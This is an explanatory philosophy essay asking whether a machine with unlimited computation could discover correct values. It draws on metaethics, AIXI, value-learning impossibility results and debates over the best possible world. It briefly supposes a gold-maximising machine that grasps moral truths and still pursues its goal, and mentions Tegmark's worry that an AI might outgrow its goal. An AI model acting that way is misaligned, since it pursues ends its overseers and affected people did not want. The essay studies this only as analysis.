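# Would unlimited computation reveal which values are correct?

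## The imagined search and what it is meant to settle

The ideal search is a thought experiment about value. Someone builds a machine with unlimited time and memory that lists every possible arrangement of the matter in a universe, and its owner then asks which arrangement is best. People who bring up the machine usually want to know whether a single answer from it would show that some values are correct, whatever human beings happen to care about. That question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

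The idea gets much of its appeal from a comparison with chess. Grandmasters disagree about openings, but a machine that could follow every line of play to its end would settle whether White can force a win, regardless of anyone's taste. Perhaps disagreements about how the world ought to go also persist because nobody has the computing power to check. The comparison is imperfect in at least one way, since the rules of chess define what counts as winning, and philosophers dispute whether anything similarly defines what makes one world better than another.

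The idea of such a search is older than computers. In his *Theodicy* of 1710, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described God surveying all possible worlds and creating the best of them. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagined a "goodness" function that gives a value to every possible arrangement of the elementary particles in the universe. There are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) of these arrangements. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Stephen Wolfram (2010), a physicist who runs a software company, described a "computational universe" of all possible programs, which his company searches for useful algorithms by testing trillions of candidates. Leibniz believed that there is a best world to find, but Tegmark and Wolfram doubt that anyone could learn what to prefer from a survey alone.

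An outcome here means a complete arrangement or history of a world, in every respect that could matter to how good that world is. A snapshot of matter is too little to judge by, because two worlds could end in the same arrangement of particles although one of them got there through a century of torture, and most people would want the torture to count. Many systems are what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, concluded that AIs will never explore every path open to them, whatever their resources. The ideal search, however, is assumed to have unlimited computation and to run every history to the end, so any difficulty left over has nothing to do with speed or memory.

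Spelled out, the reasoning that the machine invites goes roughly like this:

1. A machine with unlimited computation could inspect every outcome and compare each with all the others.
2. The comparison would show one outcome to be the best.
3. The machine has no upbringing, tribe or self-interest to distort its answer, so the values that put that outcome on top are the correct ones.
4. A sufficiently capable AI would arrive at those values too, and would act on them.

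Someone can doubt any of these steps while accepting others. To say exactly which step is in doubt, we need more precise terms for "best" in step 2 and "correct" in step 3.

### What "best" means

In one possible outcome, Music, a million people live long and happy lives devoted to music. In another, Science, a million people live equally long and happy lives devoted to research. In a third, Rock, the universe is bare stone with nobody in it. A scoring rule is a function or ranking that determines which outcomes are better than others, and it can be built from a single relation, "at least as good as". Music is better than Science if Music is at least as good as Science but Science is not at least as good as Music. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are not comparable.

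Four terms follow from that relation:

- A best outcome is at least as good as every other.
- A uniquely best outcome is better than every other.
- An unsurpassed outcome is one than which no other is better, though some may be equal to it or not comparable with it.
- A complete ranking is one in which, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.

Different rankings of Music, Science and Rock pull these terms apart.

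| Ranking | Best | Uniquely best | Unsurpassed | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music above Science, Science above Rock | Music | Music | Music | Yes |
| Music and Science equal, both above Rock | Music and Science | None | Music and Science | Yes |
| Music and Science not comparable, both above Rock | None | None | Music and Science | No |
| Music above both, Science and Rock not comparable | Music | Music | Music | No |

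When Music and Science are equal, the machine can truthfully report a tie for first place. When they are not comparable, it can still rule out Rock, but it can't truthfully name a winner or report a tie, because neither Music nor Science is at least as good as the other. The last ranking in the table has a single top even though some options below it can't be compared, so a ranking doesn't have to be complete to have a single top. Completeness doesn't guarantee one either. If whole numbers are ranked with larger ones as better, the ranking is complete, but every number has a better one above it. A complete ranking of infinitely many outcomes could lack a top in the same way.

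### What "correct" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral statements purport to report facts and that at least some of these statements are true. Some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought and practice. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the first version "minimal" realism and the second, which adds objectivity, "robust" realism.

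The ideal search concerns the robust version of moral realism. Anyone who asks whether the machine could show values to be correct, whatever people care about, is asking about stance-independent truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks, feels or wants about them. In the encyclopedia's example, a diamond would still be made of carbon if everybody believed otherwise, but a diamond worth $1,000 would be worth more if everybody thought it was. Robust realists think moral truths are like the fact about carbon. In *Moral realism*, Dancy (2011) says that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way.

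Independence from stances is easy to confuse with independence from minds. A realist can accept that suffering exists only in minds and still hold that it is bad regardless of whether anyone thinks so.

Each theory reads the sentence "suffering is bad" differently. Naturalist and non-naturalist realists both think it states a fact. Naturalists think badness is a natural property, one that fits within a scientific picture of the world. If being bad consisted in making some creature less happy, for example, then suffering would have that property and the sentence would be true. Such an identity could be a discovery, just as it was a discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, which nobody could have learned by reflecting on the word "water". Non-naturalists follow G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that no natural property is the same thing as goodness. They think the sentence ascribes a further property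 to suffering, beyond everything a psychologist or neurologist could record about it. Naturalists and non-naturalists may well expect different things from a machine that inspects matter, but they agree that suffering would still be bad if the whole world came to admire it.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are such stance-independent truths, but for different reasons. Error theorists agree with realists about what "suffering is bad" means, but hold that nothing has the property it ascribes. On their view the sentence fails to be true, just as an atheist thinks "God loves you" does. Expressivists hold that the sentence expresses an attitude rather than reporting a fact. Their view descends from A. J. Ayer, who held in 1936 that "stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On that model, calling suffering bad expresses horror at it, and horror is neither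 true nor false.

Subjectivists and constructivists think the sentence can be true, but that its truth depends on valuers. To a subjectivist it means something like "I disapprove of suffering", which is true whenever the speaker does disapprove. To a constructivist, suffering is bad because creatures who value anything are committed to thinking so, or because they would agree on it after reasoning in a specified way. Some versions appeal to idealised values, which are the values a person would hold after full information and unlimited, undistorted reflection. Even then, without valuers, actual or imagined, nothing would make the sentence true.

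Which views count as anti-realist depends on how realism is defined. Subjectivists and constructivists meet the standard for minimal realism, and count as anti-realists only because robust realism requires more. Jussi Suikkanen counts relativists as anti-realists in a 2024 abstract listed on PhilPapers, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account a relativist can be a realist. For example, someone might think that different duties bind different castes, and that this is an objective fact about the universe. A naturalist theory can also be anti-realist. One example is a theory that identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of, which posits nothing that science could not accommodate.

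None of these labels settles what anyone can know about morality. If moral facts do not depend on what people think, everybody could be wrong about them, so a realist needs a separate argument that even an ideal searcher could discover them. An anti-realist can still believe in moral knowledge, much as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth even though its worth depends on what people will pay.

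Neither camp begins with an undisputed advantage. It is less clear than supposed that common sense favours realism, because studies meant to test for belief in objective morality have often tested for belief in universal morality instead. Realists also have to explain how facts that place demands on people could exist independently of anyone's desires or practices. Expressivists have to explain how "suffering is bad" can follow an "if" or serve as a premise in an argument, just as "the cat is brown" can, when it is not obvious that an exclamation can do either.

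### Four questions

With the vocabulary in place, the argument for the machine breaks up into four questions.

1. Does a given ranking of outcomes have a single top? The answer depends on the shape of the ranking, and a realist and an error theorist can work it out together.
2. Can a search supply the ranking, or does somebody have to put one in before the machine can compare anything?
3. Is one ranking privileged, in the sense that reality itself, and not only some group of valuers, marks out its values as the ones to hold? Robust realists and their rivals disagree about this.
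4. Would the searcher be moved by such a ranking if it found one? Knowing which outcome is best and working to bring it about are at least different things to describe, whether or not they can come apart in practice.

A silly scoring rule shows how independent the answers are of one another. Suppose we rank outcomes by the largest number of gold atoms they ever contain at once, and break ties by position in the machine's list, with earlier entries ranked higher. If the list is finite, the ranking is complete and exactly one outcome is best. But the search did not supply this ranking; someone chose it beforehand. Hardly anyone would call it privileged either, since ranking by silver would identify a best outcome just as rigorously. Whether the result moves the machine to act depends on its design. A machine designed to print answers will print the best outcome and stop, whereas one designed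 to bring about that outcome will start making as much gold as it can.

Now suppose that a privileged ranking does exist, and that it places Music and Science above Rock but leaves them incomparable with each other. The ranking has no single top, but it is still a stance-independent truth that either inhabited world is better than bare stone. The gold-making machine might learn this truth and understand it perfectly. According to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, the machine could then go back to making gold.

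## A search needs a rule for scoring outcomes

Take a universe small enough to check by hand. It consists of four switches, each either off (0) or on (1), so it has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible worlds, from 0000 to 1111. Any laptop can list them all. To say which is best, however, the laptop needs a scoring rule, and its owner could choose any of these:

- Count the ones. The world 1111 is then uniquely best.
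- Count the changes between neighbouring digits. The worlds 0101 and 1010 have three changes each and tie for first place.
- Count the digits that match 0110. The uniquely best world is then 0110 itself.

| World | Ones | Changes | Matches with 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0101 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1010 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every number in the table is a plain fact about these worlds. What people could disagree about is which column matters.

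Leaving ties aside, there are 16! (16 × 15 × … × 1) ways to rank the worlds from best to worst, or about 21 trillion. Each world comes first in 15! of these rankings, about 1.3 trillion. So even a machine that inspected every world and every ranking would find that no world comes first more often than any other.

Someone who feels that 1111 is obviously the best string is probably reading 1 as "more" and assuming that more is better. If each 1 stood for a person in pain, 0000 would seem just as obviously best. In both cases, the preference comes from what the person thinks the digits mean and what they care about, and the list of strings doesn't include that information.

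### Tegmark's search for a final goal

The real universe offers richer candidates for a rule than counting digits. Tegmark went looking for one among the quantities that physicists can define, and his argument has five steps:

1. The goals that people usually give machines, such as winning a chess game or driving somewhere legally, are well defined because they cover a limited time and a known setting.
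2. A final goal for the whole future has no such limits. Quantum effects aside, a fully defined one would fix the place of every particle at the end of time. It isn't clear that time has a well-defined end, and an arrangement reached earlier would typically not last.
3. A "goodness" function would have to score every possible arrangement of particles. We would like the ones that people prefer to score higher, but the vast majority contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience to judge them by.
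4. Human beings have preferences only because evolution shaped them to reproduce. Words such as "good", "meaningful" and "happy" trace back to that process, so they may have no rigorous definition in terms of particles.
5. Some quantities probably do have a rigorous definition, but nobody has found one that would also be desirable to maximise.

The first quantity in step 5 is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Closed physical systems already evolve to maximise it, and without gravity the result is a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Tegmark's other candidates include the share of all matter that is part of one kind of organism, such as humans or *E. coli*, the computational capacity of the universe, and an AI's ability to predict the future. He also lists "causal entropy", a proxy for the range of future opportunities open to a system, and integrated information, which the neuroscientist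 Giulio Tononi equates with the amount of consciousness.

Consciousness comes closest to being an exception, because a universe without consciousness has no meaning on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". But a rule that counted only consciousness would score 10 billion people in unbearable suffering above 9 billion happy ones, and Tegmark doubts that the first outcome would be better.

For the ideal search, the problem of definition is less serious than it looks. A machine with unlimited memory could store a score for every arrangement, just as we can for 16 worlds, and the resulting rule would be perfectly well defined. It would also be one of an enormous number of such rules. The harder part is "desirable", and here Tegmark relies on a standard that he didn't get from physics. He rejects entropy and sheer quantity of consciousness because he already thinks some outcomes are better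 than others. In places he seems to mean by "desirable" that humanity survives, which is a standard a moral realist might not share. His conclusion is also only that nobody has found a suitable goal so far, and he reaches it from a short list. (He has a separate worry that an AI might outgrow its goal, but that concerns what the AI would do, not where the rule comes from.)

### Wolfram on where goals come from

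In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) gave a reason to expect any such survey to fail. He thinks that brains, clouds and turbulent fluids all carry out computations of about the same sophistication. If he is right, their particular biology, psychology and cultural history set human beings apart, rather than their intelligence. He thinks human goals come from these particulars too, so a box on a desk could think as well as any brain and still have no goals of its own. Human goals also change over time, and a person from a thousand years ago would be baffled to see someone spend an hour walking on a treadmill.

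The program searches at Wolfram's company, for example, each start from a purpose that somebody supplies. One of them composes music, but only because someone gave it a test for whether a piece matches a certain style. Wolfram compares the work to mining, where there is plenty of magnetic material in the ground but people have to decide what to use it for.

Wolfram ends the essay with a scene from the far future. People have uploaded their minds into a computer, "a box of a trillion souls", and next to it lies a rock. Electrons move in elaborate ways in both. He says they differ because the box's activity derives from the history of human civilisation and the rock's from geology. He then wonders what purpose the box could have, since from a present-day point of view every soul in it is playing video games forever.

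The scene is a problem for anyone who thinks sophisticated computation is valuable in itself, because on Wolfram's view the rock would then be worth about as much as the box. It gives weaker support to the claim that everything depends on history. Suppose the box held a trillion alien minds with no connection to our civilisation. Most people would still rescue it from a furnace before the rock, presumably because of what those minds could feel. Wolfram could answer that sympathy for aliens is also a product of human history, and he may be right. But our knowledge of the multiplication table is a product of human history too, and that doesn't determine whether the table is correct, just as the origin of a goal doesn't settle whether the goal is good.

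Wolfram also told the podcaster Joe Walker, in an interview quoted in the forum post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, that there is no way we should be that is "imposed by mathematics". He added that people who ask for AIs that behave as people aspire to behave will find that different people and cultures aspire to different things. Disagreement by itself proves little, since people can disagree about questions that have answers. But the 16 worlds support his remark about mathematics, because arithmetic can show that 1111 has the most ones without showing that ones are good.

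### AIXI and its reward

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has worked out in detail what an ideal agent with unlimited computation would do. He calls the agent AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described the theory behind it as "parameter-free", which could suggest that nobody has to supply its values. The formula shows otherwise. AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles numbered 1 to m, and in cycle k it chooses its action as follows, in the version given by Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

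a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) Σ<sub>q : U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- q is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
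- U is a universal machine, one that can run any program. The condition under the last Σ keeps only those programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the observations (o) and rewards (r) in question. Programs that contradict the agent's past experience drop out.
- r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub> is the total reward from the present cycle to the last.
- The alternating max and Σ signs stand for planning. At each future cycle the agent picks the best action (max), and it averages over everything the environment might send back (Σ). The "arg max" at the front picks out the action that comes out highest.

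AIXI receives its rewards from the environment, along with its observations. In Hutter's chess example, the environment sends +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. If we swap the rewards for winning and losing but leave the formula unchanged, AIXI will play to lose, and unlimited computation will make it very good at losing. Hutter also imagines a robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines the state of its battery and body with rewards and punishments from a teacher, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

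In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from maximising rewards to maximising any continuous utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one function over another. They also had to consider how to score histories that end early, which some researchers interpret as the agent's death.

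One of their examples shows how much can depend on that. Each turn, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky one with a reward of 2 but a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first turn's reward is multiplied by a half, the second's by a quarter, and so on. If the turns lost to an early end count as 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If they count as 1 each, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Even an agent that knew everything about the odds would still need to be told what an early end is worth.

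### Choosing the simplest rule

Perhaps a neutral principle could determine the scoring rule, so nobody would have to pick one by hand. Simplicity is a natural candidate because AIXI already relies on it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts by assigning higher probability to simpler environments and reward functions. Someone might go further and declare the simplest scoring rule correct.

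Taken literally, this proposal fails because the simplest scoring rule gives every outcome the same score, so the laptop would report a sixteen-way tie. If we rule out ties for first place, we still have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. A second programmer might label the first and last switches the other way round, so that the world we write as 0110 is 1111 to her. When she counts ones, she picks our 0110. In her notation, our rule of counting ones becomes counting matches with 0110. Each programmer has a short, natural rule and thinks the other's is arbitrary. Wolfram similarly observes in *Possible purposes*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, that producing the digits of π looks like a sensible purpose only to someone who works within traditional mathematics.

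The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It also depends on the choice of universal machine, which serves as the language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this dependence is often harmless. Switching machines changes the lengths by at most a constant, and when the task is to predict a sequence, that adds only a limited number of mistakes. Enough data therefore makes up for a bad choice of machine. Our toy universe provides no further data, so nothing would correct a bad choice of language.

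Leike and Hutter found that the choice of starting beliefs can be disastrous for AIXI. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct starting beliefs that give high probability to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, if the agent ever departs from that policy. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from it, so it never finds out that departing would not lead to hell. They call these starting beliefs the dogmatic prior and conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats bad priors as a known limit on AIXI.

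*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if we try to single out one natural machine to measure by, by requiring that other machines can imitate it with a short program, we only move the choice to the reference machine used for the comparison.

These results are about an agent's beliefs and apply to scoring rules only by analogy. Even if someone found a natural language, I doubt it would make the proposal work, because "the simplest rule is the correct one" would still be a claim about value that needs its own argument.

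### Inferring values from behaviour

Another way to get a rule without moral premises is to infer it from what people do. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a version of this idea with unlimited computation and data. An observer could even put a person into any simulated environment, with fake memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. The observer would use all this data to infer a utility function for an AI to maximise.

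In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They assume the observer knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The policy depends on two unknowns: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows only that p applied to R gives the policy. For any reward function, some planner produces that same policy.

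Suppose a woman who controls the four switches always sets them to 0111. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants exactly 0111 and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants as many ones as possible but always slips on the first switch.
- She wants 1000 and reliably does the worst she can by her own lights.
- She wants nothing in particular, and setting the switches to 0111 is just what she does.

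Watching her for longer won't help, because all four predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. Any pair of planner and reward function contains enough information to work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another rewards the person for doing whatever they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so choosing by simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

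The explanation that most of us would accept is probably more complex, because it has to include the details of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this greater complexity and leave it as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because a language could be designed to make the true explanation the shortest.

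People work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, that they could not have learned from observation alone. One such assumption, raised in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. A participant pointed out that this could also be wrong, since people might ask for freedom from manipulation but do better if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about.

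The theorem doesn't rule out using evidence other than behaviour, such as brain scans, but someone would still have to say which brain activity counts as wanting and which as error. Even a perfect inference would reveal only what somebody values. That might be enough for a subjectivist, but a robust realist would still want to know whether the person values the right things.

### What computation adds

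Once someone has supplied a rule, computation matters a great deal. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, introduces the subject with a salad bar. A customer can quickly taste each ingredient separately and take all the good ones, but some of them, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, can taste bad together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and n ingredients allow 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 salads, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. With 50 ingredients, considering a billion per second would still take 13 days.

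Stenseke's formal statement of the problem includes the taste of every possible salad in the input, so the only difficulty is finding the top of a ranking that the customer already has. Many moral problems have the same form, because the value of a plan can depend on how its parts combine. Stenseke examines problems from several ethical theories and finds most of them intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

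The ideal search avoids much of this because it has all the time it needs. But some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case of them, however long it runs. AIXI is also uncomputable, so the imagined machine may have to be more than a very fast computer. These are limits on finding the best outcome under a rule, and removing them would not produce the rule.

Computation can also help people who are still choosing a rule. A machine could work out that, in Tegmark's example, maximising consciousness favours 10 billion sufferers over 9 billion happy people, and many supporters of the rule would then give it up. A long search might find thousands of such cases that nobody had thought of, but somebody would still have to judge whether each implication is unacceptable.

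### The realist reply

A moral realist can accept nearly all of this. The examples show that a physical description of the outcomes doesn't include a rule for scoring them, but it doesn't follow that no rule is correct. A machine that prints every possible equation about adding small numbers will print both 7 + 5 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 13, with nothing to mark which one is true, yet only the first is. On this view, one of the 16! rankings can likewise be correct even though it appears on a list with all the others.

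An anti-realist will answer that we have an agreed way to check sums but not rankings. A commenter on *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* tries to provide one for rankings, following Immanuel Kant in thinking that the basic moral rules are a priori, or knowable without observation. Wolfram had argued in the interview that ethical questions can't be separated from one another. He said that someone choosing between killing three giraffes and killing eighteen llamas would end up tracing religious beliefs and the supply chain for wool.

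The commenter's simpler example is speaking loudly. This seems permissible, and doing it on a Monday changes nothing. It seems wrong in a public library, but fine again if the library has invited you to talk about your new book and there is no microphone. What libraries and microphones are for is an empirical matter, but the commenter thinks that the rule that makes such facts relevant is not empirical, and that philosophers have already discovered it.

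People reach these verdicts easily, which is some evidence that they share a rule. It is much weaker evidence that the rule is stance-independent, because people who grew up with the same library manners would find the verdicts just as easy. The commenter also agrees with Wolfram that someone would have to give an AI the right rule to make it moral.

Naturalist realists can reply that if badness is a natural property, such as pain, then a machine that records every pain has recorded everything bad. But the machine could not rank outcomes until it learned that badness and pain are the same, and it could not learn that from its record of pains. Non-naturalists and error theorists never expected to find goodness in an inventory of particles. All three views predict a list of outcomes without scores, so finding such a list gives us no reason to prefer one view to another.

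## Endless improvement: whether there is a best possible world

Suppose somebody has given the ideal search a scoring rule that ranks every pair of outcomes consistently, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If there are finitely many outcomes, there is always a best one, possibly tied with others. To find it, the machine compares the first two outcomes on its list, keeps the better one, or either if they are equal, then compares that one with the third, and so on. The outcome it holds after the last comparison is at least as good as all the others. For the 16 switch worlds, this takes 15 comparisons.

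With infinitely many outcomes, the comparisons never end, and there may be no best outcome. If the values run 1, 2, 3 and so on, every outcome is worse than the next. This can happen even if value has an upper limit. If outcome n has a value of 1 − 1/n, the values run 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so each outcome is better than the one before, but none reaches 1.

Both cases rank the outcomes identically, with each outcome better than the one before it. They differ only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. In the first case, wherever someone stops, some other outcome is better by a billion. In the second, someone who stops at outcome 1,000,000 knows that no other outcome is better by as much as a millionth.

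More searching wouldn't change either result. We know there is no greatest whole number because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. As Strickland points out in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, nobody shows this by getting a person or a machine to write all the numbers down.

Two conditions together guarantee that even an infinite set of outcomes has a best one. The set must be compact, which means roughly that any endless sequence of its outcomes keeps returning ever closer to some outcome in the set. The ranking must also be continuous, so that value never jumps between outcomes that are almost the same. The set of outcomes worth 1 − 1/n is not compact, because the sequence doesn't approach any outcome in the set. If we add a limiting outcome worth 1, that outcome is the best.

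Including a limiting outcome among the options doesn't provide a best one if value drops at the limit. Suppose trustees can spend a charitable fund only once, and spending it in year n does 1 − 1/n units of good. Later dates converge on "never", so including "never" makes the set of options compact. But an unspent fund does no good, so "never" is worse than every date except the first, and every date is still worse than a later one.

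### Room for one more

Physics may limit the number of outcomes. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, that is about 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits. The number of states that a measurement could reliably tell apart is then at most 2 raised to that power, which is enormous but finite.

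Quantum mechanics also allows infinitely many blends of these states. But the blends of finitely many states form a compact set, so a continuous ranking of them still has a highest-ranked member. If time never ends, even a region with only two states has infinitely many possible histories. The number of histories is finite if we also limit the duration and ignore differences too brief for anyone to detect.

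People often argue that there can't be a best possible world because one more happy person would always make a world better. This argument works only if worlds can be unlimited in size or duration. In a region with limited space and energy, another person eventually won't fit, or will fit only by making everyone else worse off. Nobody knows whether our universe is finite, but even if it is, a larger one seems possible. So there may well be a best arrangement of a fixed amount of matter for a machine to find, even if there is no best possible universe.

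### Leibniz and his opponents

Leibniz thought that God does nothing without a sufficient reason. If every possible world had a better one above it, God would have had no sufficient reason to create any particular world, so Leibniz rejected an endless series of improvements. *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* (Climenhaga 2018) quotes a passage of the *Theodicy* in which Leibniz also answers the objection that any creature could be more perfect. He replies that this may be true of a creature, but it doesn't follow for the universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future eternity.

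The first argument is useless to anyone who doesn't already believe in a God who had to have a reason. The second shows only that his opponents can't reason directly from creatures to universes, and they have other arguments. Climenhaga describes three:

- Take any world and add one more happy person.
- Take any world and add one more species, since variety is good too.
- Take our world and make an Irish terrier's toothache slightly less painful.

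The terrier example comes from a 1983 article by R. K. Perkins. It may show that our world isn't the best, but it doesn't show that no world is, because a world without pain can't be improved that way. We can repeat the other two steps forever if there is no limit on size. But the first of these assumes that an extra happy life always makes a world better. Someone who ranks worlds by average happiness would disagree whenever the newcomer is no happier than average. To rule out a best world on that view, we would have to claim that there is no limit to how well off a single creature can be. George Schlesinger defended roughly this claim from the 1960s on, and his critics replied that there may well be a limit.

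### Jove and Thor

If there is no best world, a creator has an awkward choice to make. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, in *God and Possible Worlds*, set out an argument that many philosophers have used against the existence of God:

1. If what a creator made could have been better, then the creator's action could have been better.
2. If the action could have been better, then the creator could have been better.
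3. If there is no best world, any creator could have made something better.
4. So if there is no best world, no creator is perfect.

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder argued against the first premise in 1994 with a story about a creator called Jove, who sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then picks an acceptable one at random. Suppose world n has value n, Jove accepts every world from 1,000 upwards, and he happens to get world 4,012. A better world was available, but the Howard-Snyders think Jove can justifiably choose this way and that no other creator need be better than him.

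William Rowe replied by imagining a rival creator, Thor, who won't settle for the world Jove got and creates a better one. The Howard-Snyders answered that Rowe hadn't shown that a creator could coherently have a higher standard than Jove's. Edward Wierenga added that Jove and Thor each choose a world with infinitely many acceptable worlds above it and infinitely many below, so it's hard to see how Thor's standard is higher. Rowe insisted that Thor's standard is higher.

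Thor has the same problem as Jove, since someone else could refuse to settle for Thor's world. This fits Rowe's argument that nobody in this position could be unsurpassable. But it doesn't show that Jove did anything wrong, and Rowe himself had said that if there were no best world, a creator wouldn't be to blame for choosing one that could be improved on.

Picking at random is also harder than it sounds. Jove can't give every world from 1,000 upwards the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the chances would add up to more than 1, and if it were zero, they would add up to 0. He could give the first acceptable world a chance of one half, the next a quarter, and so on, but then he favours the worst of the acceptable worlds. The owner of an ideal search would have the same difficulty. A complete ranking without a top can rule out any amount of rubbish, but somebody still has to decide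 where to draw the line and what odds to use above it. (What a missing best would mean for moral realism is a separate matter.)

### Trade-offs between goods

Strickland does not accept that worlds get better without end. He agrees that there is no limit to the happiness, virtue or number of free creatures in a world, because it could always contain more creatures. But he thinks that two other goods have a maximum. One is the simplicity of a world's laws, which is greatest when they apply to everything, everywhere and always. The other is variety, which is greatest when a world contains every type of thing that can exist together. He also thinks that some goods conflict. For example, laws with more exceptions could make people happier but would be less simple. The best world would then have the best trade-off between the goods rather than the most of each.

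There can be a best possible world even if no world has both the most happiness and the most variety. Suppose that a world's units of happiness and variety must add up to 10, and that its value is the two multiplied together. A world with 6 of one and 4 of the other is worth 24, while a world with 5 of each is worth 25, the highest value possible.

But conflict between goods doesn't guarantee a best trade-off. Suppose instead that variety is 100 divided by happiness, and that a world's value is the sum of the two. More happiness always means less variety. Still, a world with 100 units of happiness and 1 of variety is worth 101, one with 1,000 and 0.1 is worth 1,000.1, and further increases in happiness raise the total without limit. Strickland accepts that we would need to know how the goods are related and how much each matters to calculate the optimum, but we would also need to know this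 to be sure that an optimum exists. He makes a good case that the idea of a best world is coherent, but a much weaker case that such a world exists.

### Every universe worth creating

A possible world can contain many universes that are cut off from one another in space and time. In *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, Kraay (2010) assumes that an objective threshold separates the universes worth creating from the rest, and describes a world that contains all the universes above the threshold and no others. Any different world must either leave out a worthwhile universe or include one that isn't. Either change seems to make the world worse, so he concludes that, if God exists, this multiverse is the unique best of all the worlds God could bring about.

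The argument allows believers to accept that our universe has faults without conceding that our world could be better, since a faulty universe may still be worth creating.

*In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) objects that there is no such thing as "all" the worthwhile universes. If a multiverse can contain a copy of a good universe, it could contain two copies, or infinitely many. Infinite collections come in different sizes, called cardinal numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there is no largest one. So however many copies one multiverse contains, another multiverse could contain more.

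Kraay denies that a world can contain exact copies, so Rubio also gives a version of the argument without them. It starts with a very good universe that includes a mathematician with a favourite number. For any cardinal number, there could be a nearly identical universe in which that number is the favourite. All of these universes seem worth creating. If they formed a set, its size would be the largest cardinal, which is impossible.

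The contradiction depends on the assumption that all the things that aren't sets form a set. Rubio thinks this follows from the usual picture of sets as built up in stages, starting with ordinary objects. A defender of Kraay could reject the assumption or limit how many universes are possible, but would have to justify the limit.

### Worlds of infinite value

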